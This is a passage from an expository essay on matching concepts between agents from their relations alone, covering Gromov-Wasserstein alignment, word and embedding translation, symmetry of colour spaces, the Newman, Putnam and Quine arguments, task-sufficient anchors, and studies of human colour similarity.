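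This procedure can stop at a local optimum, a matching that no small change improves even though a quite different one would score better. Vedula, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable unsupervised alignment of general metric and non-metric structures*, list this among the weaknesses of existing solvers, and found that one optimised implementation ran out of memory above 25,000 points. They train two neural networks to place both sets of points in a common space, where matching them is a single, much easier problem. The trained networks can also be used to match new points. The method can compare distances by rank instead of size, which should help when one system's distances are a stretched version of the other's, because stretching that preserves the order of the distances doesn't change their ranks.

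### Translating words without a dictionary

Much of the earlier work on matching without known pairs was about translating words. A program learns vectors for English words from English text and for Spanish words from Spanish text. The orientation of each set of vectors is arbitrary, like the quarter turn between A and B, so comparing an English vector directly with a Spanish one is no use. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) matched up to 20,000 words per language by comparing the distances between words within each language, then used the matches to estimate a rotation for the rest of the vocabulary.

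When translating from English to Spanish, the Gromov-Wasserstein method's first choice was correct for 81.7% of test words. A method by Conneau and colleagues, which also used no known translation pairs, did equally well, and a method that started from a dictionary of 5,000 words reached 81.2%. The word vectors came from the Spanish and English Wikipedias, which cover similar topics. From English to Russian, the Gromov-Wasserstein method scored only 45.1%, compared with 52.4% for Conneau and colleagues' method.

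A harder set of vectors came from texts that were less comparable across languages. On English and Finnish, the Gromov-Wasserstein method got 6.8% right, which rose to 18.3% after Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola brought both tables of distances into the same range. Two other methods that use no known pairs got 33.5% (Artetxe and colleagues) and 1.6% (Conneau and colleagues). Matching from relations can therefore be as accurate as using a dictionary when the languages and texts are alike, but it is easy to overlook that similar texts help.

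### Matching words with pictures

Matching words with pictures is a stricter test, because the two systems learn from different kinds of input. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether a child could in principle work out which word goes with which kind of object without ever hearing the word while the object was present. They took word vectors based on 840 billion words and word fragments of web text, and built a second system from about 9 million pictures. For any mapping between the two, they calculated an alignment correlation: the rank correlation between the two similarity matrices, with matched concepts placed in the same order.

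Roads and Love then sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy, from completely wrong to completely right, and checked whether more accurate mappings had higher alignment correlations. The rank correlation between accuracy and alignment correlation rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 for 10 concepts to 0.67 for 30, 0.96 for 100 and 0.98 for 300. They didn't search for the best mapping, so they showed that the relations contain the information needed to match concepts, but not that a learner could find the right mapping.

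Even with many concepts, the best-scoring mapping can be wrong. Roads and Love measured this with alignment strength, which is 1 if no wrong mapping scores higher than the correct one and 0 if every wrong mapping does. It averaged 0.50 for random sets of 10 concepts, so a wrong mapping scored higher about half the time, and rose to 0.945 for 59 concepts. Adding a third system, built from sound recordings, raised it from 0.50 to 0.61 for 10 concepts, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 for 59.

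Mistakes are also likely to be between similar concepts. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, reduced the alignment correlation by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for swapping pear and violin. The same reasoning applies to red and orange. Such mistakes are harmless for some purposes but can be dangerous, as when an agent confuses an edible mushroom with a poisonous one.

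Roads and Love's picture system learned which labels, such as object names, appear in the same annotated picture, rather than learning from pixels. It used the same algorithm that had produced the word vectors. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the labels and the algorithm. They also tried a network that learned from pixels without labels and report a relatively high alignment strength, which makes it less likely that the labels explain all of the agreement.

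Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, went further by searching for the matching itself. They averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of one class, such as cats, and a language model's vectors for several descriptions of that class. They then tried to match the picture averages with the description averages using only the distances between averages within each model. The search therefore used information about which pictures belonged together, but not about what they showed.

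For ten classes, it is possible to find the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein score with certainty. The vision model DINOv2, which learns from pictures without any text, did best. One pairing of a DINOv2 model with a language model matched 72% of the classes correctly on a standard set of small pictures, and another matched all ten on a related set. Random guessing would get 10%. Roads and Love's results would suggest much lower accuracy with so few concepts. One likely reason for the difference is that some classes, such as cats and airplanes, are very different from each other, whereas Roads and Love drew their ten concepts at random.

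Schnaus and colleagues also compared search methods on one ten-class problem, using the vision model CLIP.

| Method | Average score | Found the lowest score | Classes matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 1.73 | 0% | 10% |
| Usual Gromov-Wasserstein solver | 0.64 | 0% | 2% |
| FAQ (another local solver) | 0.62 | 0% | 1% |
| MPOpt (combines several solutions) | 0.36 | 50% | 49% |
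| New solver | 0.34 | 100% | 60% |

The two local solvers reduced the score by more than 60% compared with random matching, yet they matched fewer classes correctly. A fairly low score is therefore no evidence of a good matching here if it comes from the wrong local optimum. Even the matching with the lowest score mislabeled four of the ten classes, although CLIP had learned from pictures paired with text, which gave it anchors that DINOv2 lacked. Poor search and a misleading optimum both cause errors on this problem, and only the search can be improved.

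On larger problems, accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that more concepts make matching easier, because larger sets also contain finer distinctions and the models represent some classes differently. Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairs to select sets of classes on which the two models agreed, then tested matching on those sets. Their good results for up to about 40 classes therefore show that some sets of that size can be matched, but not that an arbitrary set would be. Their solver could prove that a matching was the best one only up to size 40, and its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so doubling the number of classes takes about 32 times as long.

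They also tried the matching without knowing which pictures belonged to the same class. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the pictures of the ten classes by their vectors, and the solver assigned a name to each cluster based on its distances to the other clusters. The best combination of models classified 51.5% of the pictures correctly, without using any picture–word pairs at any stage. This is poor for a classifier, but five times better than chance.

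### Translating whole texts

An embedding model turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Different models give the same text unrelated vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network called vec2vec to translate one model's vectors into another's. They trained it on one model's vectors for a million texts and the other model's vectors for a million different texts, so it never had both models' vectors for the same text.

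In vec2vec, an adapter for each model carries its vectors into a common space, and another adapter carries them out into the other model's space. Training pushes the network towards four results:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones. A second network learns to tell them apart, and vec2vec learns to make this harder.
- A vector that goes to the other space and back should return to where it started.
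- A vector that passes through the common space and returns to its own model's space should come out unchanged.
- Two texts should have the same dot product, a measure of similarity, before and after translation.

Only the last of these directly compares relations, though the others also depend on how the texts are spread out in each space.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating a text's vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same text. From GTR to GTE, two embedding models with different underlying networks, it did 93% of the time, and the average cosine between a translation and its target was 0.87. Across all pairs of text models with different underlying networks, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. When two models had the same underlying network, their vectors were already close enough to match almost perfectly without translation,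 so those pairs are a weak test of vec2vec.

A Gromov-Wasserstein solver scored about 0% on every pair of models with different underlying networks, even though its task was easier because Jha and colleagues gave it vectors of the same texts from both models. It may have gotten stuck in a local optimum. Vec2vec also has fewer ways to go wrong, because it must learn one translation that works for a million texts instead of matching each text separately.

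Vec2vec isn't easy to train, however. Jha and colleagues trained it from several random starting points and kept the best result. When translating from GTE to GTR, the success rate fell from 91% to 0% if they removed any one of the dot-product term, the round trip between spaces, or the check for realistic vectors in the common space. So preserving relations was essential to this method but not enough by itself. Training on 10,000 GTE vectors gave a success rate of 1%, while training on 50,000 gave 81%.

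The translated vectors kept much of the texts' meaning. Using only these vectors, an existing text-reconstruction program recovered some information about the contents of up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by a language model. This suggests that leaking vectors can be unsafe even when the model that produced them is secret, and it is good evidence that vec2vec found more than a superficial resemblance between the spaces.

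### When the agents know about different things

Many of these results fit a remark by the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *Internal Communication*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he wrote that the smaller two languages are, the harder it is to translate between them, "not because there are too many meanings, but because there are too few". He was thinking of simple agents within a mind, such as one that can only switch two others on. The fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that any of them matches something another agent does.

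ABSURDIST had trouble with three concepts for a different reason than Minsky's. Every concept in those noise tests had a counterpart, but in such a small system it had too few relations to identify that counterpart. The concepts of Minsky's agents may have no counterparts. A larger vocabulary helps with both problems only if the agents share the new concepts, because concepts that only one agent has add no relations that can be compared across the two.

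ABSURDIST can tolerate a small mismatch between systems. In one test, Goldstone and Rogosky hid a pattern of three concepts inside a system of seven, and the program found it. In another, two people share the concepts of mushroom, fungus and spores, but only Joan has the concept of truffle and only John has morel. Competition between units tends to pair the two leftover concepts, since neither has another partner, but here their distances to the other concepts differed enough for the program to leave both unmatched. If those distances had been similar, the program would probably have paired truffle with morel, and an observer with only the two tables could not have detected the error.

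Vec2vec's results also became much less reliable on unfamiliar material. The two models were trained on different texts, but all of them came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, the success rate for translating from GTR to the model E5 fell from 84% to 1%, though it still reached 100% between two models with the same underlying network. Translation into CLIP, which was trained partly on pictures, succeeded at most 35% of the time. Some concepts may have no counterpart in another medium. Schnaus and colleagues give the example of "freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a picture.

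One remedy is to supply some pairs. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small number of pictures with captions, then refines the match on unpaired data.

Even a perfect match doesn't reveal what the matched concepts are about. In 1991, the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum claimed that if the concepts in an enormous database of knowledge were renamed G001, G002 and so on, a person could still work out what each must be. But that person would be matching the database to their own concepts, which are already connected to things in the world. If neither system had such connections, as with two Chinese–Chinese dictionaries, a match would show which entries correspond but not which of them are about dogs.

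## When do relations leave the match undetermined?

Noise, poor search and missing counterparts can all spoil a match. Even without these problems, an observer might be unable to tell which concept goes with which, because several matchings could fit the two similarity matrices equally well. This happens when the relational structure has a symmetry, meaning that some of its concepts can be exchanged without changing any relation. Max Newman, Hilary Putnam and W. V. Quine raised worries that apply even to structures without symmetry.

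### Twelve hues on a circle

Suppose that agents A and B each have twelve concepts of hue, evenly spaced around a circle like the hours on a clock face, with red at twelve o'clock. Each hue is one step from its two neighbours and six steps from the hue opposite, and the two agents' similarity matrices are identical. There are 479,001,600 ways to pair A's hues with B's, and only 24 of them preserve every distance. Turning one clock face by zero to eleven hours before laying it on the other gives twelve of these matchings, and flipping it over before turning it gives the other twelve.

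A symmetry is a reordering π of an agent's concepts such that D(π(i), π(j)) = D(i, j) for every pair i and j, where D is the distance within the agent. If a matching preserves all distances, reordering A's concepts by π before applying it gives another matching that preserves them. So two agents with the same structure have exactly as many distance-preserving matchings as the structure has symmetries. All 24 matchings of the hues have a Gromov-Wasserstein score of zero, so more precise measurements would not help choose between them, though they could have separated red from orange in the earlier three-colour example.

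If the observer picked one of the 24 matchings at random, she would pair only one hue in twelve correctly on average. The correct matching pairs all twelve hues correctly, six of the flips pair two each correctly, and the other seventeen matchings pair none correctly. Picking at random from all 479 million possible matchings would give the same average, but any of the 24 would at least pair neighbours with neighbours and opposites with opposites.

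An anchor for red, at twelve o'clock, leaves two possible matchings, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps one o'clock with eleven, two with ten, and so on. The mirror image also keeps the hue at six o'clock in place, so a second anchor there doesn't rule it out. A second anchor on any of the other ten hues leaves only the correct matching.

| Known pairs | Matchings left | Hues paired correctly, on average |
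|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 |
| Red | 2 | 7 |
| Red and the opposite hue | 2 | 7 |
| Red and any other hue | 1 | 12 |

Adding concepts can also break a symmetry. Suppose both agents have a concept of fire that lies close to red, a little less close to orange, and farther from purple, which is on red's other side. The observer can identify fire in both matrices because it isn't on the hue circle, and its distances to the hues then leave only one matching, without anyone having to point at anything.

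### The asymmetries of human colour

Human colours are not evenly spaced, so they have fewer symmetries. In 1999, the vision scientist Stephen Palmer took up the old puzzle of whether red could look to one person as green looks to another, and worked out which exchanges of colours would leave people's judgements about colour unchanged. Besides similarity, he considered which colours look like mixtures. Red, green, blue and yellow can each look unmixed, whereas orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. Reversing the rainbow, the simplest exchange, runs into a problem here because it would send red, which looks unmixed, to violet, which looks like a mixture of red and blue.

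It is easier to see what remains if we describe colours by three pairs of opposites: red and green, blue and yellow, black and white. We could reverse any combination of the three, which gives eight possibilities, including reversing none. But the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If we exchanged blue and yellow without also exchanging black and white, people would notice that "yellow" had become the darker colour. That leaves three exchanges besides doing nothing:

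- red with green;
- blue with yellow, together with black with white;
- all three pairs at once.

Palmer thought that these three exchanges might go undetected, depending on whether certain colour categories count as part of the structure. English has an everyday word for light red, "pink", but none for light green, so exchanging red and green would give the everyday word to the wrong colour. If such categories count, they can break the remaining symmetries. Otherwise, an observer still needs an anchor. Yellow would not rule out the exchange of red and green, but orange would determine the match because all three exchanges change it.

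The commentary *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) disputes the short list, maintaining that many other transformations satisfy Palmer's constraints. It adds that functionalists can't rely on these constraints because they reflect how human visual systems happen to have developed. This second objection matters more for matching a person with a robot whose sensors differ than for matching two people, who both have human visual systems. Another commentary, *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), argues that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside the colour space as well as inside it. In the example of the twelve hues, the relation to the concept of fire is one of these outside relations.

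### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitch, we can infer that their physical causes form a series corresponding to pitch, but we can't infer what those causes are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) compared this kind of knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture. Newman found the view attractive but thought it left us with almost no knowledge of the external world.

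Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's and Newman's sense, if we can pair their members so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, suppose one person knows three others, who don't know each other. We can define a relation that links a spoon to a lemon, a tomato and a traffic light, and links nothing else. These four objects then have the same structure as the four people. We could do this with any four objects and any structure that four things can have. So if all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are.

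Newman argued that excluding relations defined by a list as fictitious doesn't solve the problem, because real relations are nearly as easy to find. If we name the four objects *a*, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links *a* to each of the others and is more than a list. A defender of Russell would then have to say that only important relations count, but we can't judge the importance of these relations if we know only which things they connect. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two events to be next to each other in space and time. Readers have usually taken a letter Russell wrote to Newman that April as conceding the point, but Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter's text.

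The force of Newman's objection depends on what Russell meant by knowing a structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, we know only that some relations exist that make a theory true, which tells us little more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know a great deal, because we know how particular relations connect the objects and lack only the objects' identities.

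An observer with two similarity matrices is in the better position, as long as she decided beforehand what to measure, such as how often each agent confuses two colours. If she could choose any measure for B after seeing A's matrix, she could make any pairing look perfect. For example, if A's red and orange are 0.63 apart, she could match them to any two states of B by defining the distance between those states as 0.63. A match is therefore evidence of shared structure only if the similarity measure is justified independently of the match.

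### Cats and cherries

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam began a series of arguments that raise a similar problem about what words refer to. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* describes the easiest of them, in which we reinterpret "cat" to apply to cherries and adjust the rest of the language to compensate.

Let p be any permutation of the objects in the world, such as one that swaps a cat called Nana with a particular cherry. Suppose every name that used to refer to an object x now refers to p(x), and every predicate now applies to p(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. "Nana" now refers to the cherry, and "cat" applies to that cherry and to every cat except Nana, so "Nana is a cat" is still true. If we treat relations the same way, so that "smaller than" holds between p(x) and p(y) exactly when x is smaller than y, every sentence keeps its truth value. Someone who knew every true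 sentence, and every inference from one to another, could not tell from these alone which interpretation was right.

Putnam's argument applies even to structures with no symmetry, because it reinterprets the relation words along with the objects. A symmetry of the hue circle keeps the meaning of "distance" fixed, so it can only rearrange the hues in ways that preserve every distance. Twelve hues allow 24 such rearrangements. If the meaning of "distance" can change too, every permutation works, which gives 479,001,600 interpretations.

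Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument and traces the problem to the theory that words refer to whatever would make our total theory true. He thinks this way of fixing reference works well on a small scale. A detective can introduce two names at once by saying that Jack the Ripper did this, Jill the Slasher did that, and the two are related in a certain way. If the world contains a suitable pair, the names refer to that pair, because the detective's other words already have referents. If we tried to introduce our whole vocabulary this way, no words would already have referents, and almost any consistent theory would come out true as long as the world contained enough things.

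Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he used the argument as a reductio of metaphysical realism. On that view, the world is as it is independently of our theories, so even an ideal theory might be false. Lewis defended realism and concluded instead that something besides the truth of our theory must constrain what our words refer to.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine's argument is harder to answer with anchors because it already includes one. In 1960 he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, undetached parts of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but pointing can't confirm it, because the three are always present together and pointing at one means pointing at the others.

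The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would seem to rule out "undetached rabbit part", since the ear and the tail are different parts. But he can only ask this if he has already translated the speaker's word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the speaker will say yes even if "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part". Each translation of "gavagai" can fit the speaker's answers if the linguist changes his translation of other words.

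Quine went on to argue that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, and that no further fact would make one of them right. This is a stronger claim than that linguists lack evidence. In the hue example, an anchor works because both agents already divide colours into the same twelve concepts, and the only question is which of the twelve it picks out. The linguist can't assume a shared set of concepts.

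### What could rule out the strange interpretations

A natural reply to Putnam is that cats cause people to say "cat", and cherries generally don't. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. We could reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the other words, and the sentence "cats cause uses of 'cat'" would still be true.

Lewis, partly following the philosopher Michael Devitt, thought this answer confused the requirement that a theory about causes come out true with the requirement that words actually have the right causes. The strange interpretation satisfies only the first. Lewis granted that defenders of a causal theory can't win a debate with Putnam, because he can always ask what fixes the reference of the words in their latest answer. But their theory may still be correct, and its words may refer to what they do because of the causal links it describes.

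The same distinction separates relations from anchors. Giving an agent the belief that tomatoes cause people to say "red" adds one more relation to its conceptual structure, and a permutation can carry that relation along with the rest. We add an anchor when we put a tomato in front of the agent while someone says "red", which a child can learn from without having any beliefs about causation.

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. On Lewis's view, the right interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and assigning natural referents to our words. Some groupings are more natural than others. Silver things have more in common than metal things in general, and either group is far more natural than a random assortment. Lewis describes an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.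 We can refer to this object by listing its parts, but it is a poor candidate for the meaning of an ordinary word. So is the class that contains one cherry and every cat except Nana. Philosophers therefore call natural properties "reference magnets", as the University of Manchester (2017) does in its commentary on one of Lewis's letters.

Naturalness counts strongly against the cherry interpretation but does little to settle Quine's problem. In a footnote, Lewis concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. Causal links don't clearly help either, since whenever a rabbit prompts someone to say "gavagai", its parts and stages are present too. Work on "natural latents" offers a statistical reply, based on which concepts different learners should arrive at. Philosophers also disagree about how far naturalness extends. *Reference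 Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* considers whether the possible meanings of logical words, such as "every", differ in naturalness.

These replies apply somewhat differently to two agents than to one language and the world. The observer can prefer matchings that pair simple, useful groupings with each other, without having to find the most natural concepts. This preference will mislead her if the agents find different groupings useful. A causal anchor is less likely to mislead her in this way, though it may leave several candidates open, as in the rabbit example.

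### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Two hunters could work together well even if one meant rabbits and the other meant rabbit stages, because they would chase the same animals. Mastrogiovanni develops a mathematical theory of when two embodied agents, such as robots, can leave an ambiguity unresolved. The theory starts from quantities that both agents can already express in the same terms, such as two predictions of when something will happen.

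Let q be the pair of predictions and let C(q) be what the agents can learn by comparing them. Ω_C(q) is then the set of all pairs that would have given the same result, which the agents can't tell apart. Let Θ(q) be whatever about the pair matters for the task, and let [q]_Θ be the set of all pairs for which that is the same. Relations between the predictions are sufficient when, for every q,

Ω_C(q) ⊆ [q]_Θ.

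Any difference the agents can't detect must not matter to the task. Equivalently, it must be possible to calculate Θ(q) from C(q) alone.

In the hand-off described earlier, both agents expect the object at 12 seconds, it arrives at 10, and they can compare only the difference between their predictions. Mastrogiovanni describes this case in symbols, but suppose the object starts 20 metres away and moves at 2 metres per second. Agent A looks when the object starts moving and judges its speed correctly, but overestimates the distance as 24 metres. Agent B looks four seconds later and thinks the object will arrive in another 8 seconds. Their pair of predictions, q, is (12, 12), so the difference is zero. It would also be zero for (10, 10), (11, 11) or any other pair of equal times, so all of these pairs belong to Ω_C(q).

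If the agents only have to close their grippers at the same moment, all these pairs are equivalent and the condition holds. If they must catch the object, success depends on how far each prediction is from 10 seconds. The errors are (0, 0) for the pair (10, 10) and (2, 2) for the pair (12, 12), so the condition fails.

With an anchor, a single measurement by A is enough to correct both agents' predictions, even when they disagree. Suppose both agents know that the object takes 2 seconds to travel the 4 metres from a landmark to the hand-off point. A sees the object pass the landmark at 8 seconds, so it will arrive at 10. A had predicted 12, which is 2 seconds late, and B had made the same prediction, so B's error is also 2 seconds. In general, if A's prediction is a seconds late and exceeds B's by d seconds, then B's is a − d seconds late. If B had predicted 11, for example, its error would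 be 2 − 1 = 1 second.

### How many anchors?

The sufficiency condition can also be stated in terms of symmetries. Relations are enough if the task is unaffected by any change the agents can't detect, such as one that makes both predictions later by the same amount. With the twelve hues, any of the 24 matchings will do if B only has to choose two opposite hues. To judge how far a hue is from red, B needs only an anchor for red, because the correct matching and its mirror image give the same distances from red. To fetch something orange, B needs a second anchor, because otherwise it may bring the hue on the other side of red.

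Two configurations conflict if they look the same to the agents but differ for the task. Mastrogiovanni proves that a set of anchors is sufficient exactly when, for every conflicting pair, at least one anchor takes different values in the two configurations. The hue opposite red fails as a second anchor because it has the same counterpart in both remaining matchings. If each anchor uses resources, the agents should look for the sufficient set that uses the least in total.

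When the quantities vary smoothly, there is also a lower bound on the number of anchors. Let V_C be the space of directions in which a small change to q leaves the agents' comparison unchanged, and let V_Θ be the space of directions in which it leaves the task unchanged. If m is the number of anchors, each supplying one number, then

m ≥ dim V_C − dim(V_C ∩ V_Θ).

The right-hand side counts the independent directions that the agents can't detect but that matter for the task. In the hand-off, V_C is one-dimensional, spanned by (1, 1), the direction in which both predictions shift together. The bound is 1 − 1 = 0 for synchronising the grippers, where this direction doesn't matter, and 1 − 0 = 1 for catching the object, where it does.

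A different task may need more anchors. Two robots might each estimate a box's position on the floor but be able to compare only the differences between their estimates. Both estimates could shift together east–west or north–south without the robots noticing, so V_C has two dimensions. The robots need at least two anchors to grasp the box, but if they only have to know when it crosses a north–south line, they need at least one, because its position along the line doesn't matter.

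The number of anchors needed can be higher than the bound, which covers only small changes near one configuration. If the hues formed a continuous circle instead of twelve points, a slight rotation would count as one undetectable direction, so the bound for a complete match would be one anchor. But the agents would need a second anchor to rule out the mirror image. The bound doesn't count the mirror image because no series of small rotations turns the correct matching into it. The bound also doesn't guarantee that a suitable anchor exists, since the agents may need a measurement that none of their sensors can make.

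Sometimes the agents don't need a full measurement. Suppose each prediction must be within 0.5 seconds of the true arrival time, and the agents know that their predictions differ by at most 0.2 seconds. Then a signal that shows only whether A's prediction is within 0.3 seconds of the true time can be enough. If it is, B's prediction is at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 seconds off, so the hand-off will succeed even though neither agent knows its exact error.

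### What the theorem assumes

Mastrogiovanni works out the hand-off on paper and reports no robot tests. The theory covers two agents and one fixed task at a time, with no randomness in how the agents' predictions lead to the outcome. Any anchor must also be available before the agents act. If the object had already passed the landmark when A looked, the anchor would have been useless. With three or more agents, each pair might agree well enough while the group as a whole is inconsistent, and Mastrogiovanni leaves that case open.

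For matching concepts between agents, the strongest assumption is that the agents can already convert their representations into the same quantity. In the hand-off, both agents can state a clock time, and both know that the two times concern the same event. An observer with two unlabelled similarity matrices would have to find such a conversion before she could use the theorem to determine how much of the remaining ambiguity to remove.

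Even then, her answer holds only for the tasks she has considered. Mastrogiovanni notes that agents who must handle many tasks have to preserve every distinction that any of those tasks requires. Two agents whose only task is choosing opposite hues could work together for years on a rotated matching without making a mistake, but they would make one if one agent asked the other for red paint.

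## Do people who say "red" share brain activity, relations or experience?

People who ask each other for red paint usually get it, so their concepts of red must match well enough for that. Studies of colour suggest that people with typical vision share most of the relations among colours and some of the brain activity. People blind from birth know many of the same relations without the visual activity. None of these studies shows whether any two people have the same experience of red, and philosophers disagree about whether any study could.

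### Matching 93 colours without their names

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to match one group's colours with another's from similarity judgements alone. In their online experiment, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people rated pairs of colours by how different the two looked. The colour-blind volunteers also took a version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for figures made of coloured dots. The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, but nobody rated more than 162 pairs.

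That is far too few ratings to fill in one person's similarity matrix, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. Even then, each pair of colours had only about 4.7 ratings on average (128 × 162 / 4,371). The researchers therefore placed the colours in a 20-dimensional space so that the distances between them fitted the ratings as well as possible, and used those distances as the group's similarity matrix. They then matched pairs of matrices with the Gromov-Wasserstein method, running the solver 200 times and keeping the result with the lowest score. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to check the result.

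The method gives each colour in one group a probability of corresponding to each colour in the other, so the candidates can be ranked.

| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

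These are averages over 20 random draws of groups. The draws are not fully independent, especially for the colour-blind participants, because two groups of 128 use 256 of the 257 people.

The 51% rate counts every near miss as an error. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, reanalysed the 93 colours and found that some are so alike that swapping them barely changes the similarity matrix. Their solver never got all 93 right at once, however long it ran. But with more searching, the average distance between a colour's assigned place and its correct one fell from 0.155 to 0.052, and no run scrambled the colours on a large scale. On an artificial ring of evenly spaced hues, where more searching cannot help, the same measure stayed above 0.6. The top-five rate is therefore probably a better guide to how well the two groups' colours match.

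The match between typical and colour-blind groups failed even though their matrices were fairly similar. In the pair of groups that Kawakita and colleagues examined most closely, the correlation between the two matrices was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups and 0.91 for two colour-blind groups. The match probably failed because of a local difference, since reds and greens are far apart for typical observers but close together for colour-blind ones. In the researchers' simulations, pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 could be matched almost perfectly in some cases and no better than chance in others. A correlation measures how well two matrices agree once we know which colour is which, and is a much weaker guide to whether we could work out the pairing from the matrices alone. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* reports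 a similar failure, with only 7.5% of colours matched correctly between typical and colour-blind participants despite a correlation of 0.57.

Colour-blind people still talk about colours with everyone else, because they learn colour words from familiar objects, such as tomatoes and fire engines, and from other people's corrections. So two people can be alignable for most everyday purposes even if no algorithm could match their colours from relations alone.

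The results also describe groups, not individuals. An average of 128 people would hide someone with unusual colour vision, and might not describe any one of them accurately. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the study's senior researchers, said in the University of Tokyo's news release *Is my red your red?* (2025) that "we could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, almost one for every pair of colours.

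### Why human hues can be told apart

Twelve hues evenly spaced around a circle cannot be told apart by their relations alone. Xu and Kanan also tested whether human colour judgements have this problem. They used nine vivid hues from a published brain-imaging dataset. These hues are evenly spaced in HSV, a common computer colour model that arranges hues in a circle.

To measure how close a set of colours comes to having a symmetry, they reorder the colours and calculate how much the similarity matrix changes, relative to its overall size. If D is the matrix and P reorders its rows and columns, the cost of the reordering is

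‖D − PDPᵀ‖ / ‖D‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A cost of zero means that the reordering is an exact symmetry. When Xu and Kanan calculated the distances from HSV, moving every hue any number of places around the circle cost at most 0.003. When they used people's own judgements of the same nine colours, a rotation cost 0.26.

These irregularities were enough for their solver to match the colours. It matched all nine human colours correctly in 62% of trials with 5 random starting points, and in every trial with 320. On the artificial ring, the extra starting points made almost no difference. However, the margin for human colours is smaller than the figure for rotations suggests. Among all reorderings that move at least half of the colours a long way, including those that aren't rotations, the smallest penalty is only 0.085.

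This fits Stephen Palmer's argument that human colours have few symmetries. It doesn't settle his question about swapping colours such as red and green, because nine vivid hues leave out most of the differences in lightness and saturation that he considered. Including those differences usually makes matching easier. In Xu and Kanan's simulations, the circle of vivid hues stayed symmetric even with 72 colours, but varying lightness and saturation broke the symmetry with only nine.

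### Children and adults

If language determined how similar colours look, young children who are still learning colour words might judge similarity differently from adults. In March 2025 Yusuke Moriguchi, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues reported a comparison of children aged 3 to 12 in Japan, children aged 6 to 8 in China, and Japanese adults. Participants used a touch screen to rate the similarity of pairs of colours on a four-step scale. The overall pattern of ratings was much the same across ages and in both countries, but ratings of some pairs seemed to change with age. Only about half of the three-year-olds finished the task and gave reliable answers, so the findings for the youngest group may not apply to all children of that age.

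The apparent changes with age may come from children answering carelessly. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, simulated the children by adding noise to adults' answers, with the most noise for the youngest. The simulated children showed the same age differences as the real ones.

Noise could produce this pattern on a four-step scale. Suppose everyone would rate red and blue as 1, the lowest rating, if they paid full attention. Random answers can then only raise the average. If 20% of a three-year-old's answers are random, with an average of 2.5, the child's mean rating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. For a twelve-year-old who answers randomly 5% of the time, it is 1.075. The average rating therefore falls with age even though both children see the colours the same way.

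This criticism undermines the evidence that colour relations change during childhood, but not the evidence that children and adults are similar overall. Bosten and Franklin also doubt that similarity ratings reveal anything specific to experience. Models of the basic colour signals in the visual system can account for the ratings well, and development could affect those signals at many stages, starting with the light-sensitive cones in the eye.

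### Reading one brain's colours from other brains

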